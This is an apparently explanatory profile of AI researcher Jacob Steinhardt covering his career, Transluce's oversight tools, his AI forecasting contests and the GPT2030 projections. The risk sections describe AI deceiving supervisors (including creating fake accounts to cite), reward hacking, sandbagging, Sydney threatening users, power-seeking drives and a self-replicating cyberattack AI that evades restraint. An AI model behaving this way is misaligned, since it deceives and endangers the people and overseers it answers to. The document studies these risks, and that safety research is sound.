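# Jacob Steinhardt on X: AI forecasting, oversight tools and AI risk

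## Who Jacob Steinhardt is and what he posts

Jacob Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He is also the co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for finding out what AI systems do and why. He posts on X as @JacobSteinhardt and writes longer essays on his blog, Bounded Regret. Three views recur in his posts and essays. He thinks people can forecast AI progress usefully if they state their expectations as numbers and check them later. He thinks people outside the companies that build AI need to measure its risks. He also thinks specially trained AI models can do much of the work of overseeing other AI models.

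### Career

Steinhardt was an undergraduate at MIT and earned his doctorate in computer science at Stanford under Percy Liang, who now advises Transluce. He has also been a research scientist at OpenAI and a fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a speaker biography from the Singapore Conference on AI. LawZero's short biography, *Jacob Steinhardt*, lists the OpenAI job as a postdoc. He also worked for the funder Open Philanthropy and coached for the USA Computing Olympiad, according to AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with him as a 2023 fellow of that research programme.

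LawZero credits him with writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and designing MMLU, but both were joint work. *Concrete Problems* (2016) had six authors, including first author Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. It turned general worries about future AI into five research problems that engineers could start on immediately. One was scalable oversight, or how to keep a system doing what it is meant to do when people can realistically check only a fraction of its work. Ten years later, Steinhardt's work at Transluce tries to solve that problem.

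Steinhardt co-authored the papers on MMLU (2020) and MATH (2021), two test sets for AI models. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was the first author of both. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and MATH contains 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions. For several years, AI companies quoted scores on both whenever they released a model. MATH also led Steinhardt into forecasting. In 2021 his group commissioned forecasters to predict future scores on it. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop on mathematical reasoning that progress had been much faster than the forecasters predicted.

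### Transluce

Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist with a doctorate from MIT, announced Transluce in October 2024. To transluce is to shine light through something to reveal its structure. Their founding letter, *Introducing Transluce* (Steinhardt and Schwettmann, 2024), sets two conditions for tools that the public could trust. The tools have to scale, because current methods rely on a lot of manual work by researchers, and a large model has far too much training data and too many internal states and behaviours to go through by hand. They also have to be open, because a company has a conflict of interest when it judges the safety of a product it sells.

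Transluce planned to analyse open-weight models first, because anyone can download their parameters and outsiders could therefore check the methods. Then it would take the methods to the leading companies and to governments. On the day of the announcement it released three demonstrations that together covered models from Llama-3.1 8B, a small open-weight model made by Meta, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One reader asked in the comments how this could work on the last two, which are closed. Outsiders can send prompts to a closed model and read the replies, but they can't look at what happens inside, so only part of the toolkit applies to the models that most people use.

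In *Oversight Assistants*, Steinhardt (2026) gave another motive for founding the lab. If good oversight required the most capable general-purpose AI, only the companies racing to build it could do the oversight. If a specialised model is enough, universities, non-profits and governments can do it too, without building the systems they judge. He also told AI2050 that very few resources go into understanding models compared with training them.

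Steinhardt runs Transluce and Schwettmann is its chief scientist. Conrad Stosz, who came from the US government's centre for AI standards, heads its governance work. Transluce's appeal to donors, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, set a target of $11 million for the year and put earned revenue at about 20% of the lab's funding. So philanthropy pays for most of the work, which fits the aim of independence. But the lab is not completely separate from industry, because Anthropic, whose models it has examined, also uses Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing long records of what AI agents did.

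### The account and the essays

Steinhardt's arguments are easiest to follow on his blog, Bounded Regret, because a post on X has little room for them. (The name comes from learning theory, where an algorithm's regret is how much worse it did than the best fixed choice in hindsight.) Most of the essays also appear on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, under the username jsteinhardt. Of his 20 posts there between April 2022 and March 2025, 18 link to the blog. The one with the most votes and comments was "What will GPT-2030 look like?", his June 2023 projection of what a large model might be able to do in 2030.

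Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a long technical plan, appeared first on the lab's blog and then on LessWrong. His policy essay, Steinhardt (2026), *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, is also on the Effective Altruism Forum. The comments on the forum copies are worth reading. Under *Oversight Assistants*, for instance, readers asked whether a capable model would learn to deceive its overseer.

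He mostly publishes forecasts, announcements of Transluce's tools, and arguments about risk and policy. The GPT-2030 essay is a forecast, and a March 2025 post introduced Docent. The governance essay is a policy argument that opens with an example from outside AI. Oil and gas operations leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space, and the European Union later required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. He also ran a guest post on his blog in October 2023, titled "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", so not every opinion there is his own.

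The main posts, in order:

- August 2021: "Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting", on six questions about AI that his group had put to professional forecasters.
- July 2022: "AI Forecasting: One Year In", the first check of those forecasts, and "Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023".
- February 2023: "Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization".
- April 2023: "Complex Systems are Hard to Control".
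- June 2023: "What will GPT-2030 look like?"
- August 2023: "AI Forecasting: Two Years In".
- October and November 2023: "Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse" and "GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives", both on how advanced AI could do great harm.
- February 2024: "Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models", on AI systems that make forecasts themselves (posted on LessWrong).
- October 2024: the founding letter of Transluce.
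- March 2025: "Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)".
- 2026: *Oversight Assistants*, *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* and, from the Transluce blog, *Foundation Models for Oversight*.

Until early 2024 he wrote mostly about what AI would be able to do and what could then go wrong. Since the founding of Transluce he has written mostly about how to find out what a particular system does. He still makes forecasts. Much of *Foundation Models for Oversight* is a list of the results Transluce expects at each size of model and training set, so that readers can tell later whether the plan is on course.

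Steinhardt (2026) reported the first results of that plan in a talk on 1 September 2026, *Oversight Foundation Models*. They came from oversight models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. The largest is much bigger than the 8-billion-parameter model he had used to argue that a small specialist can beat a large generalist, so this kind of oversight may not stay cheap.

### Concepts behind the arguments

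A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI systems, usually by the percentage of right answers. Because the tasks stay the same, forecasters can predict a definite result, provided that the rules are tight. Steinhardt (2022) repeated the rules for the MATH benchmark in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. The answer for each year was the highest score that any eligible model had reached by 30 June. A model could write out its working before answering, and its developers could train it on anything except the test questions, because a model trained on those could recite the answers. The developers didn't have to release the model, but they had to report its score in a paper or an official announcement. Steinhardt would settle doubtful cases. Because unpublished scores don't count, the forecast concerns published progress and may lag behind actual progress.

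A probability forecast assigns chances to a range of outcomes, often using percentiles. Suppose someone predicts next year's best score on a benchmark and puts the 10th percentile at 30%, the 50th at 50% and the 90th at 70%. They see a one in ten chance of a score below 30%, an even chance of one below 50% (the median), and a one in ten chance of one above 70%. The range from 30% to 70% is an 80% interval because they think the score has an 80% chance of falling inside it.

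Calibration is the match between such stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. Over many questions, about 80% of the true answers should fall inside a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals. Calibration is hard to judge from only a few questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals for six independent questions, there is about a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) that at least one answer falls outside its interval. Questions about AI are also not independent, since one good idea can raise the scores on several benchmarks together. One surprising year is therefore weaker evidence about the forecasters than it appears. A forecaster can also be well calibrated by giving intervals too wide to be useful.

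The work on oversight examines the inside of language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters as numbers and passes through a series of layers, each containing many small units called neurons. For each token (a word or part of a word), every neuron produces one number, its activation. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, about 2.3 million in all. At two bytes per number, that is more than four megabytes of activations per token. This is too much for a person to read, so Transluce trains models to write neuron descriptions, which are sentences stating which inputs make a given neuron active.

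A model's activations can hold information that is missing from its reply. Steinhardt told AI2050 that he once asked a model about himself. It replied that it knew nothing about him, but when he looked inside, the representation of UC Berkeley was active. A LessWrong commenter on the founding letter also changed the activations. Llama had answered that the word "berry" contains no letter r. Using Transluce's interface, the commenter found active neurons for currencies and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is short for rupees, and suppressed them. Llama then gave the right answer, two. This is one anecdote about one word, but it is stronger evidence than observation alone because suppressing the neurons changed the answer.

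In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Formally, training looks for the parameters θ that maximize the average reward, E[R(y)], where R(y) is the reward for an output y drawn from the model π_θ. Chatbot developers often base the reward on people's ratings. A well-known weakness of the method is reward hacking, in which the model gets high rewards without doing what its designers wanted.

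Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a judge, a language model that scores whether a response meets a written criterion. Transluce gives the example of testing for sandbagging, which means doing worse on purpose. A program gives a model the same coding tasks twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. The judge rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program counts that as sandbagging. No person has to read the replies, and the result can be used as a reward to train another model to find such cases. Steinhardt's hopes for AI oversight depend on this arrangement, because he thinks finding an example of bad behaviour is hard and checking one is comparatively easy. However, a model trained on a faulty judge's scores will learn the judge's faults.

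## Can AI progress be forecast?

Steinhardt thinks AI progress can be forecast, but that most people go wrong by starting from today's best systems and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable. He calls this a zeroth-order forecast. In a fast-moving field it is too low, because the gains that feel reasonable are usually smaller than those of recent years. A first-order forecast extends the measured rate of progress, then adjusts for anything likely to slow it down or speed it up. He also wants forecasters to give a full probability distribution, which commits them in advance to how surprising each result would be.

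### The contest of 2021

In August 2021 his group commissioned six questions from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Two were about how much computing power different countries and organisations use for AI. The other four were each about the best score on one benchmark on 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 (recognising actions in short videos) and adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying small pictures that an attacker has altered to fool the model). Hypermind paid out $5,000 in prizes per question under a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe.

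The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. In *AI forecasting one year in*, his first review of the contest, Steinhardt placed both results in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected. They had not underestimated progress on every benchmark, though, because scores on adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of robustness, rose more slowly than forecast. Steinhardt had also underestimated progress on MATH. In 2021 he was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% as early as 2025.

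One paper accounts for much of the MATH error. Google published its Minerva model, which scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

Skilled forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution participants could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU error but not the MATH error. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, said afterwards that a score of 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast with no such limit. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. *Personal forecasting retrospective* describes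 missing badly on two questions and still finishing 70th out of 146, slightly above average, so the crowd's error wasn't due to a few weak entrants.

### Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts, based on a one-hour exercise with his research group. He explained his reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 percentage points a month, and twelve more months at that rate would take the record from 50.3% to 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early leap, so he also tried 60% of that rate, which gives 71%. He then added up the improvements that researchers could readily make to Minerva, and could easily imagine a gain of 14 points.

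A forecast distribution should also include some chance of no progress. Steinhardt counted six language-model papers since the start of 2019 that had set broad records, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For papers specifically on mathematics, he put the chance at 33%. The two outcomes are probably correlated, and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH, so he settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

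For MMLU, Steinhardt started from 74.2%, the score he calculated for a model that combined the strengths of two existing ones. Another year of progress at three quarters of the past rate would add 10.8 points and bring the score to 85%. A more cautious count of likely improvements gave 79%, and he leaned towards a median of 83%.

The results in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. Progress was a little slower than his median forecast on MATH and a little faster on MMLU.

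Steinhardt's reasoning was less accurate than his numbers. The record on MATH came from OpenAI, whose researchers had adapted GPT-4 to write out solutions step by step. He had expected a gain from more mathematical training data, but they used far less of it than Google had for Minerva. He had thought a better-proportioned large model was unlikely to appear within the year, but one did. He had also forgotten that new models would be trained on more data in general. He roughly estimated that the largest single gain, 8 points, came from training the model on its own worked solutions, a variant of an idea he had listed. Several of these errors cancelled each other out. On MMLU, he had correctly named larger models as the main source of progress.

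He then ranked the forecasters. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, came first, slightly ahead of him. The AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 study with 169 participants, came third, followed by that tournament's superforecasters and then the Hypermind forecasters. Hypermind came last mostly because of MMLU, where its median forecast was 72.5% and the actual result fell far outside its distribution. He thought Hypermind had done better than he had on MATH.

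The middle of the ranking was provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, not 2023. Steinhardt used the newer Metaculus forecast as a stand-in for the truth. It gave a 25% chance that scores on MATH would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile in 2024, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of passing the experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. If the superforecasters and experts had been well calibrated, each of these chances would have been about 5%.

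Later scoring supports him on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that, on four AI questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions settled so far, which also cover subjects such as climate technology, so the experts' advantage seems to be specific to AI.

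*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats Steinhardt's results as evidence that machine learning researchers became better calibrated between the first year and the second. The data can't show that, because his first-year impression of researchers came from informal conversations, and those who later registered a forecast may have been better informed. One participant in both contests didn't answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months.

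### The results for 2024 and 2025

The forecasts for the last two years had not been officially resolved by late 2025. Metaculus had copied the questions and their rules, but its questions on MATH, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, and MMLU, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), were closed and still unresolved. Published scores are good enough for a comparison.

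| 30 June | MATH: median forecast | MATH: best score | MMLU: median forecast | MMLU: best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (Hypermind, 2021) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| 2023 (Metaculus, July 2022) | 74% | 69.6% | 83% | 86.4% |
| 2024 (Metaculus, July 2022) | 83% | unsettled | 88% | about 88.7% |
| 2025 (Metaculus, July 2022) | 88% | about 98% | 93% | about 93.3% |

The 2025 scores are for OpenAI's o3 model and come from *simple-evals*, the company's public testing code. The MATH score needs a caveat, because OpenAI tested its newer models on MATH-500, a newer version of the test, according to a footnote in *simple-evals-continue*, a copy of that code. For 2024, *Special edition* (Thompson, 2024) gives 88.7% as the MMLU record that OpenAI's o1 broke that September. A model had scored 84.3% on MATH by August 2023, but it ran computer code to do so, and readers of Steinhardt's blog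 disagreed about whether that was allowed. Barnett (2021) asked a similar question on Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, with a deadline at the end of 2024, and the answer was 94.8%.

The crowd's forecast for MMLU was nearly exact three years ahead, while its forecast for MATH was about ten points too low. The difference fits Steinhardt's method. MMLU scores had risen steadily, so forecasters could extend the rate of improvement. Progress on MATH had essentially been one jump, from 7% to 50%, and nobody could tell from it how large the next would be.

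### GPT2030

In June 2023 Steinhardt applied the same approach to a whole system, a hypothetical large model of 2030 that he calls GPT2030. He expected it to be better than people at coding, hacking and mathematics, and he estimated how much work it could do. He later based his accounts of catastrophic risk on GPT2030.

Steinhardt first forecast how fast AI models would run. He estimated that humans think at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, which was roughly GPT-4's speed in April 2023. His median forecast for 2030 was 5 times human speed, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 0.5 to 20 times. He was still very unsure of this number after spending more than ten hours with the data on chips and model sizes. A developer can also make each copy of a model k² times faster by cutting total output by a factor of k. With k = 5, a model at 5 times human speed would run at 125 times human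 speed.

The amount of work depends on training. Whoever trains a model has a great many chips, and can use them afterwards to run copies of it. Steinhardt therefore asked how much text a model could produce with the computing power that went into training it:

1. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ for each token. The training budget would therefore pay for about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens, which is 3,400 years of thought at 500 tokens a minute.
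2. He projected 10²⁸ operations for a training run in 2030, about 33,000 times as many. Under the usual rule for dividing a budget between a larger model and more data, the amount of work grows with the square root of the budget, so it rises about 180-fold.
3. GPT-3 was four times larger than it should have been for its budget, which adds a factor of 4. The total is then about 2.5 million years.
4. Developers may run short of good text, so he lowered the 180 to 100 and gave a final estimate of 1.8 million years, with a middle half from 400,000 to 10 million.

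The factors he lists give about 1.4 million copies (3,400 × 4 × 100) rather than 1.8 million, but the difference is small compared with the range. At 5 times human speed, 1.8 million copies could each do a year's work in 2.4 months.

If training takes at most 1.2 years, the chips used for it can run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed, which Steinhardt rounded down to a million. A million copies gather a million days of experience every day, or roughly 2,500 years, which is his figure for learning. This counts as learning only if the developer can merge what all the copies have learned into one model. He thought that would work, because developers already train on batches of millions of examples with little loss.

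### GPT2030 against the end of 2026

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than Steinhardt expected. He predicted that GPT2030 would beat most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems. When he wrote, the Metaculus median for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2028. AI systems won gold in July 2025, and several had perfect scores a year later, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of one forecaster's predictions. Research problems are a better test. In June 2026, the best model got six or seven of ten basically right in a trial called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). By November, OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of operations must grow with matrix size, is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, November 2026, *Matrix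 Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The prediction about theorems has come true, or very nearly. Steinhardt also wrote that GPT2030 could automate almost all mathematics research, which remains an open question. Mathematicians told The Washington Post that AI had not yet mastered choosing which problems are worth solving.

AI can now code at the speed and volume Steinhardt predicted. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (July 2026) described moving a program of about 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. AI's judgment is further behind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees on any task.

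In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The result supports Steinhardt's forecast of strong hacking ability, but it doesn't show that models outdo the best human attackers against a defended target.

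Steinhardt guessed, very roughly, that GPT2030 could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it. One run has already lasted that long. The Quantum Insider (November 2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reported that a research system found a proof on its third day. But a computer can check a proof along the way. Whether AI can work independently for that long on projects without such a check is an open question, and *Hurtling through 2026* predicts that weak reliability and judgment will hold agents back on large ones.

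It is too early to tell whether Steinhardt's projections of speed, copies and shared learning are right. Training runs are still far smaller than he projected for 2030. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic (December 2026) put most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ operations, a hundredth of his figure. By his formula, 10²⁶ operations would be enough for about 250,000 years of work. The abilities he predicted have arrived early and with much less computing power than he assumed, so better training methods must have contributed more than his projection allowed for.

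### Objections

Steinhardt concedes that two resolved questions are very few. He points to his published reasoning as extra evidence, but that had its own mistakes. Larger samples are more useful. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most forecasts in a survey for 2025 were close. But forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. They expected a best score of 88%, and the actual best was 81%. In the tournament data, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This supports first-order forecasting, although questions about slow-moving quantities were easy for the algorithm to predict.

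Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to AI's effects on the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and benchmarks mostly contain the checkable kind. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) also criticises AI forecasters for seldom tying their questions to a decision anyone has to make.

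Steinhardt had accepted part of this in advance. He expected GPT2030 to matter most in work where data can be collected quickly and where either the results are easy to check or the task can be split into reliable steps. He also named the need for human supervision as a bottleneck. That is close to what happened, but his forecasts of abilities are still much better supported than any forecast of their consequences. In the tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so accurate forecasts of benchmarks such as MMLU are a poor reason to trust someone's forecasts of catastrophe.

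A reader of the GPT2030 forecast raised a different problem in 2023. If such a system would greatly speed up AI research, a somewhat weaker one would already speed it up, and GPT2030 would arrive before 2030. Steinhardt's method leaves room for speed-ups, and he expected GPT2030 to accelerate machine learning research, but his projection of computing power did not include this feedback. Evidence now supports the objection by pointing to a speed-up that a trend line from 2023 would miss. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research.

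### Language models as forecasters

Steinhardt has also tried to automate forecasting. In 2022 he worked on Autocast, a collection of thousands of forecasting questions with an archive of news articles, introduced in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022). Models did much worse on it than people. He pointed out that this had also been true of the MATH benchmark a year earlier, and asked whether forecasting could improve as quickly as performance on MATH had.

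His group's next attempt was *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, in February 2024. *Forecasting with LLMs*, a review of such systems, describes how it worked. The system searched for news published before a cut-off date, so that it couldn't look up the answer. It then reasoned through the question using a prompt that had worked well on earlier questions. The group had also trained its models to be better calibrated. A comparable system without that training assigned too high a probability to "yes" answers.

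Researchers usually measure such systems with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about future events. The leading models of 2024 did only about as well on it as the general public. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. Their Brier scores appeared to be better than the human crowd's but were still clearly worse than those of a group of experts.

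People disagree about whether AI can now forecast as well as the best humans. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen's guess looks much better today. Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting models, reports that the best systems, including its own, are statistically tied with the superforecaster median on ForecastBench. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays developers' accounts of beating prediction markets, though this may partly be luck. The strongest evidence that humans are still ahead is *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of 11 Metaculus analyses. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the bots by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments on questions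 about the future, and as of May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual bot. Those tournaments deserve more weight than tests on past events, because a model may have learned the answers to those tests in training.

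## What he thinks the risks are and how to govern them

In a series of essays in 2023, Steinhardt argued that advanced AI could be dangerous. Developers train AI models rather than designing their behaviour piece by piece, so models can pick up abilities and habits that nobody intended. He argues that some of these could make a capable model hard to control, and that people misusing AI would make the problem worse. In 2026 he proposed to address these risks by making AI systems cheap and easy to measure, so that governments and customers can hold developers to account.

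### Deception and planning

Models gain some abilities abruptly as they grow. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (February 2023), Steinhardt gives two rules for guessing which abilities come next. The first is that if an ability would lower training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), it will probably appear eventually, even if current models show little of it. The second is that larger models with more data tend to replace simple strategies with complex ones. For example, writing out their reasoning made small models worse at solving problems and large models better.

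He thinks deception fits both rules. He defines deception as misleading a supervisor instead of doing the task, because this earns at least as much reward. The model doesn't have to intend it. Deceiving people well requires knowing what they believe and what they are likely to check, which a model can learn from more text, more human ratings and longer conversations. A model with internet access could create fake accounts, post an answer on a forum and then cite the post as evidence.

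Deception could also appear suddenly. Suppose raters give a good honest answer 6 out of 7, a deceptive answer they don't catch 6.5, and one they do catch 1. If the model gets away with deception with probability p, its average reward for deceiving is 6.5p + 1(1 − p), which is more than 6 only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. A model whose success rate rose from 90% to 92% would therefore start to earn more by deceiving than by being honest. In practice the change would be more gradual, because some questions are easier to deceive people about than others. But tests on a slightly weaker model could still find almost no deception.

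Steinhardt expects models to learn long-range planning too. People write with plans in mind, so a model that can represent plans is better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning can then teach the model to use this ability to earn reward. A model that considers many long-term plans has more opportunities for reward hacking. For instance, an assistant told to maximise its user's success and well-being might slowly persuade the user to want less. In February 2023 he thought it more than 50% likely that deception and planning would both lead to reward hacking in future models.

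### Unwanted drives and misuse

*Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* (October 2023) defines a drive as a consistent pattern of behaviour that pushes towards some outcome. A model that invents a fact has made a mistake, but if it keeps trying to convince a doubtful user that the fact is true, it has an unwanted drive.

Reward hacking is one source of such drives. A network trained to maximise the speed of traffic on a simulated highway blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but made traffic worse overall. Drives can also come from skills that carry over to new situations, as when well-fed cats still hunt birds. Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in Bing in 2023, threatened users who revealed its private instructions. Steinhardt suggests that an instruction to keep them secret had become a drive to stop anyone from sharing them.

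More power and resources help with almost any aim, so a strong enough drive could lead a model to seek them. Steinhardt expects most drives to stay limited, as thirst does, because a model with one obsession would do badly on the rest of its training. He gives three exceptions:

- A drive may be useful almost everywhere, such as convincing people of the model's value.
- Further training on a narrow task may remove a limit that the model had learned.
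- A drive may be active so rarely in training that nothing corrects it.

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models don't resemble the older picture of an AI with an arbitrary, alien goal. Most of Steinhardt's argument still holds, because a drive doesn't have to be a goal. His inference from a stubborn habit to an unlimited search for power is weaker. His evidence in 2023 was a few conversations with Sydney and some tests in which models answered questions about what they would want, and neither shows a model acquiring resources.

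Misuse makes unwanted drives more likely. Someone who trains a model for cyberattacks rewards it for aggression, and is probably less careful than an ordinary developer. Steinhardt thought people could probably fix unwanted drives with enough effort, so he expected some of the largest risks to come from those who don't try.

### A cyberattack that spreads

In *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (November 2023), he describes four possible catastrophes involving a model with GPT2030's abilities and human-level planning, which he expected by about 2035. In one, a government trains an AI to attack a single large target, as North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014. The AI runs copies of itself on the computers it breaks into, and makes smaller versions to fit weaker machines. The government has trained it to stay on target, but the shrinking damages this restraint in some copies. Those copies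 spread fastest and soon outnumber the others. They infect a large share of the world's computers and phones and keep finding new ways in, so nobody can rebuild.

Steinhardt asked specialists whether hacked computers could run many copies of a large model. A computer security researcher was very unsure how many machines an attack could infect. Systems engineers thought that a large model would run about 1,000 times less efficiently on hacked home computers than on specialised chips. Steinhardt calculated that 2,500 copies running at that efficiency would need about 10²¹ operations a second. That was a tenth of the world's computing power in 2023, and more than ten times the capacity of the largest hacked network he projected. Smaller data centres seemed an easier target.

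In the cyberattack story, rogue copies of an AI cause the disaster. One reader, by contrast, saw the difficulty of keeping copies from going rogue as a reason to doubt that a single AI could threaten the world. Steinhardt ranked the cyberattack story among the two most plausible of the four, along with one in which competing companies push their AI systems to be ever more ruthless. For each story, he put the chance that "something like it" is possible at between 3% and 20%. The chance of it happening is lower, because a capable system would also have to attempt it and succeed.

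### His probability of catastrophe

Steinhardt thinks stories are a bad way to estimate probabilities, so in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (December 2023) he used the historical record. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Events ten times as deadly are about ten times as rare, so the chance of one that kills 10% of people is about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years. He expected AI to add another 10 percentage points, for a total of about 15%.

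His reason was that AI shares features with past causes of catastrophe. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, as pathogens do, and it can coordinate, as people do in wars. He also noted, as a counterpoint, that new technologies had not caused a catastrophe of this size before. The 10% figure doesn't follow from these considerations, and he promised to justify it in his next post. *Forecasting AI (Overview)* (November 2023) lists the planned essay as an overall estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

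Experts surveyed since then have given lower figures. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert saw a 1% chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, if AI progresses slowly. Such estimates were roughly five times as high for rapid progress, which would still be about half of Steinhardt's figure. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects to making such estimates at all, because past events can't supply the odds of human extinction from AI. Steinhardt was estimating the risk of something less extreme than extinction, and history supports his 5%, but the objection applies fully to the extra 10%, which is his personal judgment.

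### Why ordinary engineering may fall short

In *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (April 2023), Steinhardt argues that the usual engineering safety methods of using reliable parts, separating them into modules and adding backups aren't enough for neural networks. His reason is that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, which have many parts that respond to one another and to their surroundings. Ecosystems, markets and road traffic are other examples. A city that builds a highway to relieve congestion may attract new drivers and make congestion worse.

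This kind of failure comes from how the parts interact, so making each part reliable doesn't prevent it. Constant interaction also makes it hard to divide the system into separate modules. Redundancy can also make a system harder to change. If a city closes one street, drivers use the next. Similarly, a neural network often has several copies of the same function, so changing one may have little effect. Backup models may not help if developers built them all from the same base model, because they could share its faults.

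He therefore suggests other precautions. Developers should use good overseers from the start, because a model trained under careless ones could learn to fool them and then get better at it as oversight improves. They should use varied models that can check one another, train models to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, and avoid feedback loops in which AI rapidly improves itself. They should also consider not building some systems, as biologists do with certain engineered viruses.

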